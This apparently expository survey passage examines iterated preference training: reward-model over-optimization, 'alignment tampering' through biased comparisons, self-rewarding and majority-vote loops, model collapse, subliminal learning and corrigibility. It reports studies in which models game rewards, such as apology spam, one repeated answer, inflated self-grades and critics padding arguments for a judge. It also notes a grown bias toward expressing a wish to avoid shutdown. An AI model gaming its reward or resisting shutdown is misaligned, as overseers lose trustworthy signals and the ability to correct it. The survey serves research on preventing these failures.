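Over-optimization occurs when an agent is trained so heavily on a reward model's scores that the scores keep rising while its work gets worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The agent apologized more and more, and training collapsed. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same pattern appears across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the agent finishes one pass through its training data.

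One explanation is that the reward model goes out of date. It learns from comparisons of the original agent's outputs, but training leads the agent to produce outputs unlike those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this mismatch may keep standard training from finding the best agent even with unlimited data. A common remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current agent's outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the agent again. Wolf and colleagues wanted to know whether this solves the problem or only postpones it.

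### What to carry forward

In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the human judge. Its verdicts count as correct by definition, so the researchers can measure exactly how far other reward models depart from them. The agent has 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the judge's verdicts have 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

In each round, the agent writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the judge picks the better one. A new reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on its scores for 6,000 steps. The agent's reward for giving answer y to prompt x is

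R(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where R is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the agent gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it would have done so at the start of the round. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the agent has moved from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, which is a light penalty. An agent with a KL divergence of 200 loses an average of only 0.02 points per answer.

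From the second round on, the researchers must decide what to keep from earlier rounds. They can train the new reward model on the latest verdicts only, on all verdicts so far, or on a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. They can use the latest reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones by averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights into a single model. They can start the agent from where it finished the last round, from the original model, or from a point in between.

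### Four rounds with a constant judge

The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the judge's average score fell below zero once the agent's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, agents restarted from the original model kept positive scores at that divergence, however the researchers combined the data.

Pooling all earlier comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. This may be mostly because the pool holds four times as much data by round four. Drawing the same number of comparisons from a mixture of rounds was only slightly better than using the latest ones. Combining reward models brought no clear benefit at the smaller size, but with 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched pooled data by the fourth round.

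Restarting the agent from the original model was the most reliable choice. Agents that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in round two and never recovered, with average scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Their outputs had lost variety, which limited what later training could do. Starting from a model partway between the two gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs. An agent can therefore keep bad behavior it learned from an earlier reward model, even when the judge is constant and the newer reward models are better. Wu and colleagues started each run of the book experiment afresh to avoid this problem.

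For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four under every option the researchers tried. The average scores don't show all of this exploitation. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with the judge's and found that the mismatch grew again late in every round, as the agent moved away from the outputs the judge had seen.

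They also don't claim that further rounds would converge, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the agent. Suppose the reward model scores two styles of answer at 0.501 and 0.499. Changing each score by 0.002 can reverse their order, and an agent that maximizes the score will then switch styles completely. The convergence theorem for performative prediction assumes that such jumps don't happen. It also assumes that each round trains only on the latest data, whereas the best method here pooled the data from all rounds.

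### When better answers carry a bias

Retraining works against a trick like the apologies because the apologies make answers worse. When the judge compares an apologetic answer with a better one, the apologetic answer loses, and the next reward model is trained on that result. Hahm and colleagues studied cases where the unwanted feature comes with better answers. They call it "alignment tampering" when the model in training influences the comparisons in a way that reinforces its own undesired behavior, whether or not it knows that it is in training.

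They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to give two kinds of answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you." A little under half of the answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI," whatever the topic. The rest were unhelpful or harmful and left the word out. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison.

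When two similar answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI," GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But in the training comparisons, the word appeared only in the winner 41.21% of the time and only in the loser 0.12% of the time. When just one of the two answers mentioned "AI," that answer won 99.7% of the time. The imbalance was similar when 20 crowdworkers picked the best and worst answers, at 36.05% and 1.31%.

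The reward model learns which answer won but not why. It estimates the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 as

1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are their scores. To see how quality and bias become mixed, suppose that the score is R = u·Q + v·B, where Q is the answer's quality and B is 1 if it mentions "AI" and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction then depends on

u·(Q₁ − Q₂) + v·(B₁ − B₂)

If both answers mention "AI," or neither does, the second term is zero, so the comparison provides no information about v. If only one does, it is nearly always the better answer, so raising either u or v improves the prediction. The data therefore don't favor putting all the weight on u, and the reward model put some weight on both. On pairs with similar content, it gave the version with "AI" the higher score 76.9% of the time, nearly the reverse of the judge's preference.

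Training on these scores raised the bias rate (the share of answers that mention "AI") from 19.4% to 100%. The agent's answers also won more comparisons against the original model's, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought training was going well.

The bias can also pass to a model that never had it. Hahm and colleagues trained two other models, in which "AI" had no link to quality, with reward models built from the skewed comparisons. The bias rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a separate test, the bias grew even when only 5% of the comparisons were skewed and the rest came from an ordinary dataset.

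Better reward models don't necessarily help. Four independent ones all scored the version without "AI" higher when the content was similar. But when each picked the best of several answers from the biased model, the bias rate still rose with the number of answers. The answers with "AI" really were better, so a sound reward model would choose them too. Nine other biases grew under the same kind of selection, including brand promotion, populist propaganda and expressions of a wish to avoid being shut down. The growth stopped only when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good. Even a slight advantage in quality raised the bias rate from 11.0% for a single answer to 33.2% for the best of 16.

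### Five rounds with biased comparisons

Hahm and colleagues then tested whether retraining would remove the bias. They pooled all the comparisons and restarted the agent from the original model, the combination that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. In each new round, the best agent from the previous round answered 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked its answers.

| Round | "AI" only in the winner | "AI" in both | "AI" in neither | Bias rate during training |
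|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 3.12% | 55.55% | rises from 19% to 100% |
| 2 | 28.52% | 34.38% | 37.03% | rises much as in round 1 |
| 3 | 22.48% | 49.69% | 27.77% | rises much as in round 1 |
| 4 | 18.32% | 59.41% | 22.22% | rises more slowly |
| 5 | 16.88% | 64.52% | 18.56% | rises far less |

The bias grew more slowly in rounds four and five because a smaller share of the comparisons was skewed. By the end of round one, nearly every answer mentioned "AI," so nearly every new comparison was between two answers that both mentioned it. Such comparisons contain no information about v, but the reward model still learns from them to tell better answers from worse ones by other means.

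The added comparisons diluted the bias rather than correcting it. The pool grew from 5,120 comparisons to 15,360, and the number in which only the winner mentioned "AI" rose from about 2,110 to about 2,590. The number in which only the loser mentioned it stayed between six and eight. Five rounds of retraining therefore produced almost no direct evidence that the judge disliked the word.

The slowdown might not last either. An agent that mentions "AI" less often will produce a mixture of good answers with the word and bad ones without it, and comparing those teaches the bias again. This may already be happening, since the share of new comparisons in which only the winner contained "AI" rose from about 2% for round four to about 10% for round five. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the bias would settle at a moderate level or rise and fall indefinitely.

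Reducing the bias also limited quality gains. In round five, the agent's bias rate rose more slowly, but so did its win rate against the original model. Three reward-model designs meant to resist exploitation showed the same trade-off. Two kept the bias rate to at most 59% and 67%, but their agents won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the original model. With the third, the bias rate reached 100% and the agent won more than 90%.

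Some of this trade-off comes from the experiment's setup, because the researchers had trained the model to answer badly whenever it left out "AI." A model that can also write good answers without the word might lose less. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether such strong links between quality and bias arise in ordinary training. They propose detecting these links by checking whether a model's answers to a prompt fall into two distinct groups with different rewards, but this check raised a false alarm for 56% of the prompts without the trigger phrase.

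### What the judge gets to compare

Both judges stayed constant, so the different results must come mainly from what they compared. In the first experiment, exploiting the reward model made answers worse, and the judge's verdicts showed this. In the second, the judge chose the better answer nearly every time, but the reward model still learned from those correct choices a preference the judge didn't have.

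The same could happen with the novels. Suppose a reader likes slow books, but the only drafts with coherent plots are brisk. The reader picks a brisk draft each time, and the reward model learns to favor both coherence and briskness. The next novelist then writes brisk books, so the reader never sees a slow, coherent one. The target has moved away from the reader's reflective intent even though the reader's taste hasn't changed and no verdict was wrong. Comparing a brisk and a slow version of the same chapter would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to suspect that pace is the issue.

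*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that an agent can also mislead its reward model by choosing where the data come from. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent searches a ten-dimensional space for the point of highest quality. The agent trains on the reward model's scores, and the reward model learns from the true quality of the last 50 points the agent tried. The agent moves toward the best point at first but then drifts away. This "alignment collapse" is especially likely when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model can reduce it substantially.

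Their remedy is to reward the agent partly for how its outputs will affect the next reward model. In simplified form, they add a multiple of

−(R − U)·‖∇R‖²

where U is the output's true quality and ‖∇R‖ is how strongly the output's score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. This penalizes overrated outputs, particularly those with the most influence on retraining. Developers don't know U, but they can estimate the correction by checking how much an output's score changed the last time they retrained the reward model. If the score fell, the output was probably overrated.

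In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the version with access to the judge's preferences beat standard training in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. The practical version won 55%, and nearly half of its 817 comparisons were ties. Neither would do much about alignment tampering, because the judge does rate the biased answers higher.

Even without any errors in the reward model, constant preferences don't guarantee a stable agent. Suppose 80% of readers prefer happy endings to sad ones, 80% prefer sad endings to open ones, and 80% prefer open endings to happy ones. No ending is best overall, so a novelist who adapts to the latest verdicts may go round in circles. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze a training method that learns directly from such comparisons. They prove that it converges to a single fixed point from any start if

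α + sλN/2 < 1

Here α measures how closely training ties the new model to the previous round's model rather than the original. The parameter s measures how strongly each round responds to the comparisons, and λ is the share of compared answers that come from the current model. N measures how far the preferences are from indifference and is about 0.52 in the example with endings.

If training ties each model only to the original (α = 0), the models are certain to converge when sλ is below 3.8 and keep oscillating when it is above 5.8. At α = 0.9, these thresholds fall to 0.38 and 2.5. If training ties each model only to the previous one (α = 1), the models never settle.

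If people instead rank the answers consistently, the model risks losing variety, and at α = 1 it ends up giving only the top-ranked answer. Both results are reasons to go back to the original model, as Wolf and colleagues did in their best runs. Chen and colleagues found the same patterns in simulations based on human ratings of real answers. But they built the cyclic preferences by comparing different pairs of answers on different qualities, so it's unclear how often a real group of readers would produce such preferences.

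### Human judges over many rounds

Meta has run many more rounds with human judges. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each cycle, the team collected new comparisons from trained annotators and retrained the reward models on all the data so far.

Their results support pooling. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in the September batch but only 56% to 58% in the next three, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained on all four batches got between 73% and 76% in each, so it learned the new comparisons without getting worse on the old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotators' guidelines nearly the same throughout, so they deliberately limited how much the annotators' standards could change.

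Over-optimization still occurred. A reward model trained on comparisons from user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far more emojis, and average engagement among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. Engagement rose again with later versions, and the team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

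They also discard comparisons in which the two answers differ too much in length or number of emojis. This should help prevent the kind of mix-up that Hahm and colleagues studied, but only for features the team has thought to check. Rising engagement doesn't show that the model is getting closer to what users would want on reflection, since people can spend more time on an app than they would endorse.

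### A judge with a changing assistant

The judges in these experiments read the answers without a summary, critique or other help from an earlier agent. Bias could pass from round to round through the agent's weights, the pooled data or the choice of answers, but not through a change in the judge's standards, which is the route that matters most in recursive reward modeling.

If standards did shift, pooling would slow the drift. In the carry-over model with a = 1 and b = 0.02, suppose that each round trains on the average of all verdicts so far. The gap after k rounds is then

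0.02·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

After ten rounds, the gap is 0.059, compared with 0.20 when each round uses only the latest verdicts, but it still grows without limit. If a is below 1, pooling doesn't change the limit, b/(1 − a), and only delays reaching it. Pooling would also slow good changes, such as a reader's discovery that pacing matters more than they had thought. It only makes sense when the rounds share a task, because old verdicts on a spelling checker are of little use for training a model to write novels.

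In the closest later experiment, the judge stays constant while the critic that helps it changes during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The model writes a solution and then, in a separate role, a critique of it. A weaker model with fixed weights reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. If the solution earns a reward of r, the critique earns 1 − r. Training improves the model in both roles at once.

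Without the critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and at 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. This stability probably matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because on tasks without an answer key, developers can't tell when to stop training.

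But the critic was rewarded for winning, and it learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they note that a short limit can also keep the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. An assistant trained on the judge's verdicts can therefore add a new distortion.

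The experiment still doesn't test whether standards drift. The judge's weights never change, so a misleading critique can affect one verdict but can't change how the judge evaluates the next solution. To test for drift, researchers could run two versions of the loop with human judges. In one, each round's agent would become the assistant for the next round, while in the other, the first assistant would help in every round. The final reward models could then score the same answers. If their scores differed by more than they do between repeat runs of the same version, the cause would be the change of assistants.

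## Self-rewarding models and other loops without new human judgments

In all of these experiments, the judge was separate from the agent being trained. A self-rewarding model does both jobs. It answers a set of prompts, scores its own answers and trains on the scores, and the new version then repeats the cycle. The user's share of the evaluation shrinks from level to level in recursive reward modeling, but in this loop it is zero from the start, so people's preferences can affect the result only through the starting model. Such loops are cheap to run, and researchers have followed some of them for hundreds of training steps, long enough to see models improve and then collapse.

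### The first self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of grading that they had checked against human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, they trained the model to prefer the answer with the highest average grade to the one with the lowest.

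| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Grade-school math score | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Answer length relative to model 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Model 1 was trained only on the human data, so the table covers only two rounds of self-rewarding. The model's grading moved slightly closer to people's rankings in the second row without any new human examples, which is encouraging. But most of its grading skill came from people, since the human-based grading examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

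The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 picked the winners, and AI judges tend to favor long answers. Yuan and colleagues raised this problem and left open whether their loop was prone to reward hacking. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, they also preferred the later models' answers. They expected the gains to level off eventually.

### Training on majority votes

Much of the later work uses math problems, because researchers can check the answers even if the model in training can't. In one common method, the model answers each problem many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most frequent one.

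Training a model to give its own majority answers can raise accuracy without teaching it anything new. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems many times each, and on each problem it gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. It is right 60% of the time on 70 of the problems and 40% of the time on the other 30, so its accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but it never solves the other 30 problems again.

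In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that such training drives the probability of the majority answer to a problem toward 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

Self-training can still produce large gains at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about double the starting level. On two of the three training sets, the model did as well as one trained on the correct answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on correct answers kept producing gains. By the end, the model wrote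 nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

A model that gives the same answer to every question earns full reward, because all the votes agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was doing this by step 846. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer.

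He and colleagues tested five rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, since every extra word lowers that probability, while rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

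*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance declined sharply in three models trained by majority vote, while a version that also compared answers to rephrased questions stayed stable. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that safeguards like this still tie the reward to the model's own answers, so agreement doesn't independently guarantee that the answers are correct.

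### Models that grade themselves

Grading can fail the same way voting does. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer grade-school math problems with little written reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The model graded its own answers and trained on the grades. Within two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a five-round run, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

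Models from other developers also accepted wrong answers. A panel of three, which accepted an answer only if all its members did, passed 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy the panel, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73% in a smaller test.

The overstatement can't exceed the model's error rate, so it is smaller for accurate models. When the same model could reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was 9 points. Collapse isn't certain even at lower accuracy. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Google model, and the grades became inflated in three runs.

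A developer who tests such a loop with a judge similar to the one used in training may not notice the problem. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows that if a test shares a fraction λ of the training judge's bias, it overstates the gain by λ times the increase in that bias. For example, if training inflates the judge's scores by 10 points and the test shares half the bias, a model that hasn't improved appears to have gained 5 points.

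They also reviewed 90 studies of systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving. In 14 of these, the system could change its own evaluator, and 8 of the 14 reported no fixed outside reference for those changes. Some loops in the review stalled. One system's error rate on its feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds, but its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38.

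### A proof of convergence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why self-rewarding models improve. They replace the model's grade with a simpler reward. For answer y to prompt x in round t, it is

rₜ(y|x) = log πₜ(y|x)

where πₜ(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives that answer. The model earns the most for the answer it was already most likely to give. This differs from what Yuan and colleagues did, since a model may be unlikely to write a certain answer and still grade it highly when it sees it.

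Fu and colleagues then define the policy condition number κₜ, which measures how little probability the model puts on its own top answer:

κₜ = the average over prompts of 1/πₜ(top answer)

A model that is certain of every answer has κ = 1, and one that gives its top answer half the time on every question has κ = 2. κ can be very large for long answers. If the top answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003 and κ is about 38,000.

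With a high κ, one round of training may not be enough. Fu and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the new model's top answer still has a probability of at most one half is at least on the order of

√(κ₀·log|Π|/n)

where n is the number of training examples and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from.

Repeated rounds bring κ down. After T rounds,

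κ_T ≤ U + qᵀ(κ₀ − U), with q roughly 1/(1 + √(nc))

Here U is a fixed point and c is the lowest probability the model assigns to its top answer on any prompt in any round. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, q is about 1/11, so after three rounds the bound includes less than a thousandth of the initial excess over U. In this sense, the update is a contraction and the starting model's influence fades exponentially.

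The main theorem limits how often the final model is unsure. The share of prompts on which its top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most on the order of

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the top answer and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets contains the starting model's κ₀ and shrinks with every round, while the first term stays.

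Further rounds can at most halve the bound. Because c covers every round, including round 0, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, so the term that fades is never larger than the one that stays. With the same n and c and κ₀ = 50, the expression in brackets is 17.1 after one round, 10.6 after three, and never less than 10. The starting model still affects the term that stays, because it helps determine c.

### When the favored answer is wrong

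Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 60% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia, and "Canberra," the right answer, 40% of the time. Each round, training maximizes the expected log-probability reward minus the KL divergence from the previous model, with the divergence given a weight of 1. This squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1.

| Round | Sydney | Canberra | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
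| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.165 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

By the theorem's measure, this is a success, because κ falls to its minimum. The proof doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the last column would be the same if "Canberra" had started at 60%.

The contraction applies to κ, but the models themselves can move apart. For example, two models that initially answer "Sydney" 49% and 51% of the time both have κ = 1.96. After eight rounds both are almost certain of their answer, but the first answers "Sydney" less than 0.01% of the time and the second more than 99.99% of the time. Each model's log-odds double every round, which is a carry-over of 2.

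Fu and colleagues prove that a model rewarded for its own probabilities becomes confident if it has enough data and one of its answers is sufficiently more probable than the others. Calling the result "alignment" also assumes that the starting model's top answers are mostly what people want. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference." Pretraining and human feedback may well make the assumption true for ordinary questions. It is least safe for tasks that people can't judge, because nobody could have corrected the starting model on them.

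### How other problems can correct an answer

The Sydney example treats one question in isolation, but a real model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change its answer to another. He et al. trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding its confidence. For 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already favored. But in another test, training on six problems where the model mostly rewarded wrong answers led it to correct its answers to two other problems.

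*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how training can still move a model in the right direction when some labels are wrong. Each update combines the effects of hundreds of problems. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the correct labels push it in a common direction. Flipping each label at random with probability ε shrinks the average update by a factor of 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, so at ε = 0.2 the average update is 60% as large.

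Errors that follow a common rule don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the labels according to the length of the answers. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.29. When 31% of the labels were flipped, it was −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction. Random and rule-based label errors differ in the same way as random error and constant bias in the carry-over model.

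The errors of majority votes were mostly of the harmless kind. Twenty steps of majority-vote training corrected 13 of 66 hard problems that were outside the training data and had a wrong majority answer, about three times as many as expected by chance. Training on correct answers still did better, raising majority accuracy on a standard test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote training. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over nine steps than independent errors would.

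These results make self-training on math look safer than the Sydney example suggests. They are less reassuring about judging novels, where a shared preference for brisk pacing would bias every label the same way.

### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists had already studied iterated learning, in which one person learns a language or a rule from examples and then produces the only examples the next person learns from. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed chains of Bayesian learners, who start with a prior (a probability for each hypothesis before they see any data) and update it on the examples. If all the learners share a prior and each picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability, the first teacher's influence disappears in the long run, and each hypothesis turns up in proportion to its prior probability.

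Suppose each learner reads one chapter and must infer whether novels should be brisk or slow. The prior probability of "brisk" is 60%, and a chapter matches its author's belief 90% of the time. If the first author believes in slow novels, the chance that a learner believes in brisk ones is 22% after one step, 54% after five and 59.4% after ten. If the first author believes in brisk novels, the chance after ten steps is 60.4%. Each step multiplies the difference between the two chains by 0.63, so this is a true contraction with a carry-over of 0.63. With three chapters per learner, the carry-over rises to 0.90 and the first author's influence fades more slowly, but the chance still converges to 60%.

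Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate the prior. If they start with a 60% preference for "brisk" and a chapter matches its author's belief only 55% of the time, they choose "brisk" whatever they read, so the 60% preference becomes 100%. Training that maximizes a reward has a similar effect.

Later work qualified the result. Amy Perfors and Daniel Navarro showed in 2014 that if the things people talk about also influence which examples they produce, the outcome depends on the world as well as on the prior. In 2018, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found that when learners have different priors, those with the most extreme biases often have a disproportionate influence, and the outcome may not match the group's average. A series of identical assistants would fit the original theorem more closely, with the base model's built-in tendencies as the prior. One strongly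 biased assistant in a varied group could distort the series out of proportion to its share of the group.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when generative models train on other models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before, and the output got worse over the generations. Keeping 10% of the original human text made the decline much smaller.

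Rare material disappears first. Suppose each model estimates the mean and variance of novel length from 100 novels by the previous model. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original, and very short and very long novels have become much rarer. The mean also drifts randomly, because each round adds sampling error.

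Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers usually keep their old data. For linear regression, they proved that error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the previous round's. If each new batch is instead added to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. Round k's data make up only 1/k of the pool, so their noise adds variance in proportion to 1/k², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6.

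Even when old data is kept, the accumulated effect of a constant bias grows without limit, because round k adds 1/k instead of 1/k². The same happened when rounds with a = 1 pooled their verdicts.

Synthetic data can do harm even when the error stays bounded. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed later in 2024, in a simplified setting, that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. Self-rewarding loops also select among their outputs, which these models of collapse leave out. This selection can remove errors if the judge is sound, but a model that judges its own outputs reinforces its existing preferences.

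### Subliminal learning

A model's preferences can also pass to another model through data that seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then kept only the correctly formatted sequences and trained a second copy of the original model on them. After training, the copy named the owl as its favorite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. When the numbers came from a model that earlier training had made misaligned, the copy gave some harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

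The effect mostly disappeared when the student and teacher had different base models. Cloud and colleagues partly explained this by proving that if the two start with the same parameters, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher's outputs on any data can't move the student further from the teacher overall, and usually moves it closer. Later that year, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the effect.

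In recursive reward modeling, carry-over could happen this way without passing through the user's verdicts. Leike and colleagues allowed for agents that are copies of one another. If developers trained a new novelist partly by having it imitate its assistant's spelling reports, it might pick up the assistant's taste for brisk pacing, and a user who checked every report would find nothing wrong. The experiments involved imitation, however. An agent that learns only from scores on its own work receives much less information from the assistant, and it is unclear how much could carry over through scores.

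### New verdicts at every level

Unlike all these loops, recursive reward modeling has the user give new verdicts at every level. These verdicts bring in outside information, much as the world does in Perfors and Navarro's version of iterated learning. How much this information helps depends on how much the assistant shapes the verdicts.

Suppose developers train each new agent from the same base model, which gives a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time. The log-odds of that answer are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The user's unaided verdicts would lower them by 1, which cuts the wrong answers to 36%. From level 2 on, the user gives weight s to the assistant's own leaning and 1 − s to their unaided view. If L(k) is the log-odds of the wrong answer at level k, then

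L(k) = 0.405 − (1 − s) + s·L(k−1)

At level 1, there is no assistant, so L(1) = −0.595. The shares of wrong answers are:

| Weight on the assistant, s | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.41 | 36% | 39% | 41% | 42% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 36% | 43% | 48% | 56% | 65% |

The weights 0.41 and 0.75 come from Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, in which people moved 41% of the way to the AI's answer on average and 75% by the end. The other numbers are invented. For any s below 1, the series approaches the same end point whatever the first agent was like, so the user's verdicts prevent the runaway confidence of the Sydney example. But at s = 0.75, the agents end up wrong more often than the base model, even though the user's own judgment favors the right answer at every level. At s = 1, the user only repeats the assistant,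 and the odds of the wrong answer grow by 50% at each level without limit.

Asking for the user's own verdict first might keep s down. Zhou found that a model judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and check it against the one shown, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also trained a model using rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the answer it was grading. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The trained model didn't become more accurate, but its grades were no longer inflated.

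These judges were models with fixed weights, and people may behave differently. In the faces experiment, people's first answers shifted even though they gave them before seeing the AI's. Committing to an answer first also works only if the judge can do the task. When Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 computer programs, writing their own solution first made larger models less likely to overrate the winner, but it made the smallest model more likely to, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A user who needs an assistant to judge a 600-page novel or a chip design may also be unable to do the task well enough for committing first to help.

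## Christiano and his critics on whether errors correct themselves

In the loops described so far, errors shrink only if the user's own judgment, old data or an outside check happens to reduce them. Paul Christiano has argued that an assistant that is trying to help the user will also point out its own faults, so errors could shrink from level to level even if nobody gets the first level exactly right.

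He made this argument about iterated amplification, in which a person works with many copies of an AI agent on questions that none of them could answer alone. Developers train a new agent to give the team's answers by itself, and copies of the new agent then help the person with harder questions. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, lists amplification and recursive reward modeling as separate proposals, but in both a person relies at each level on agents from the level before. These agents help do the work in amplification and help judge it in recursive reward modeling. The dispute has mostly been about amplification, so the arguments have to be adapted somewhat before they apply to the novelists.

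### The basin of attraction

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls an agent corrigible if it helps people correct mistakes in how they built it, stay informed about what it is doing, clarify their own preferences and remain in control. To do this, it needs only a rough idea of what they want. Someone who knows little about a user's taste in novels can still predict that the user doesn't want to be lied to about novels.

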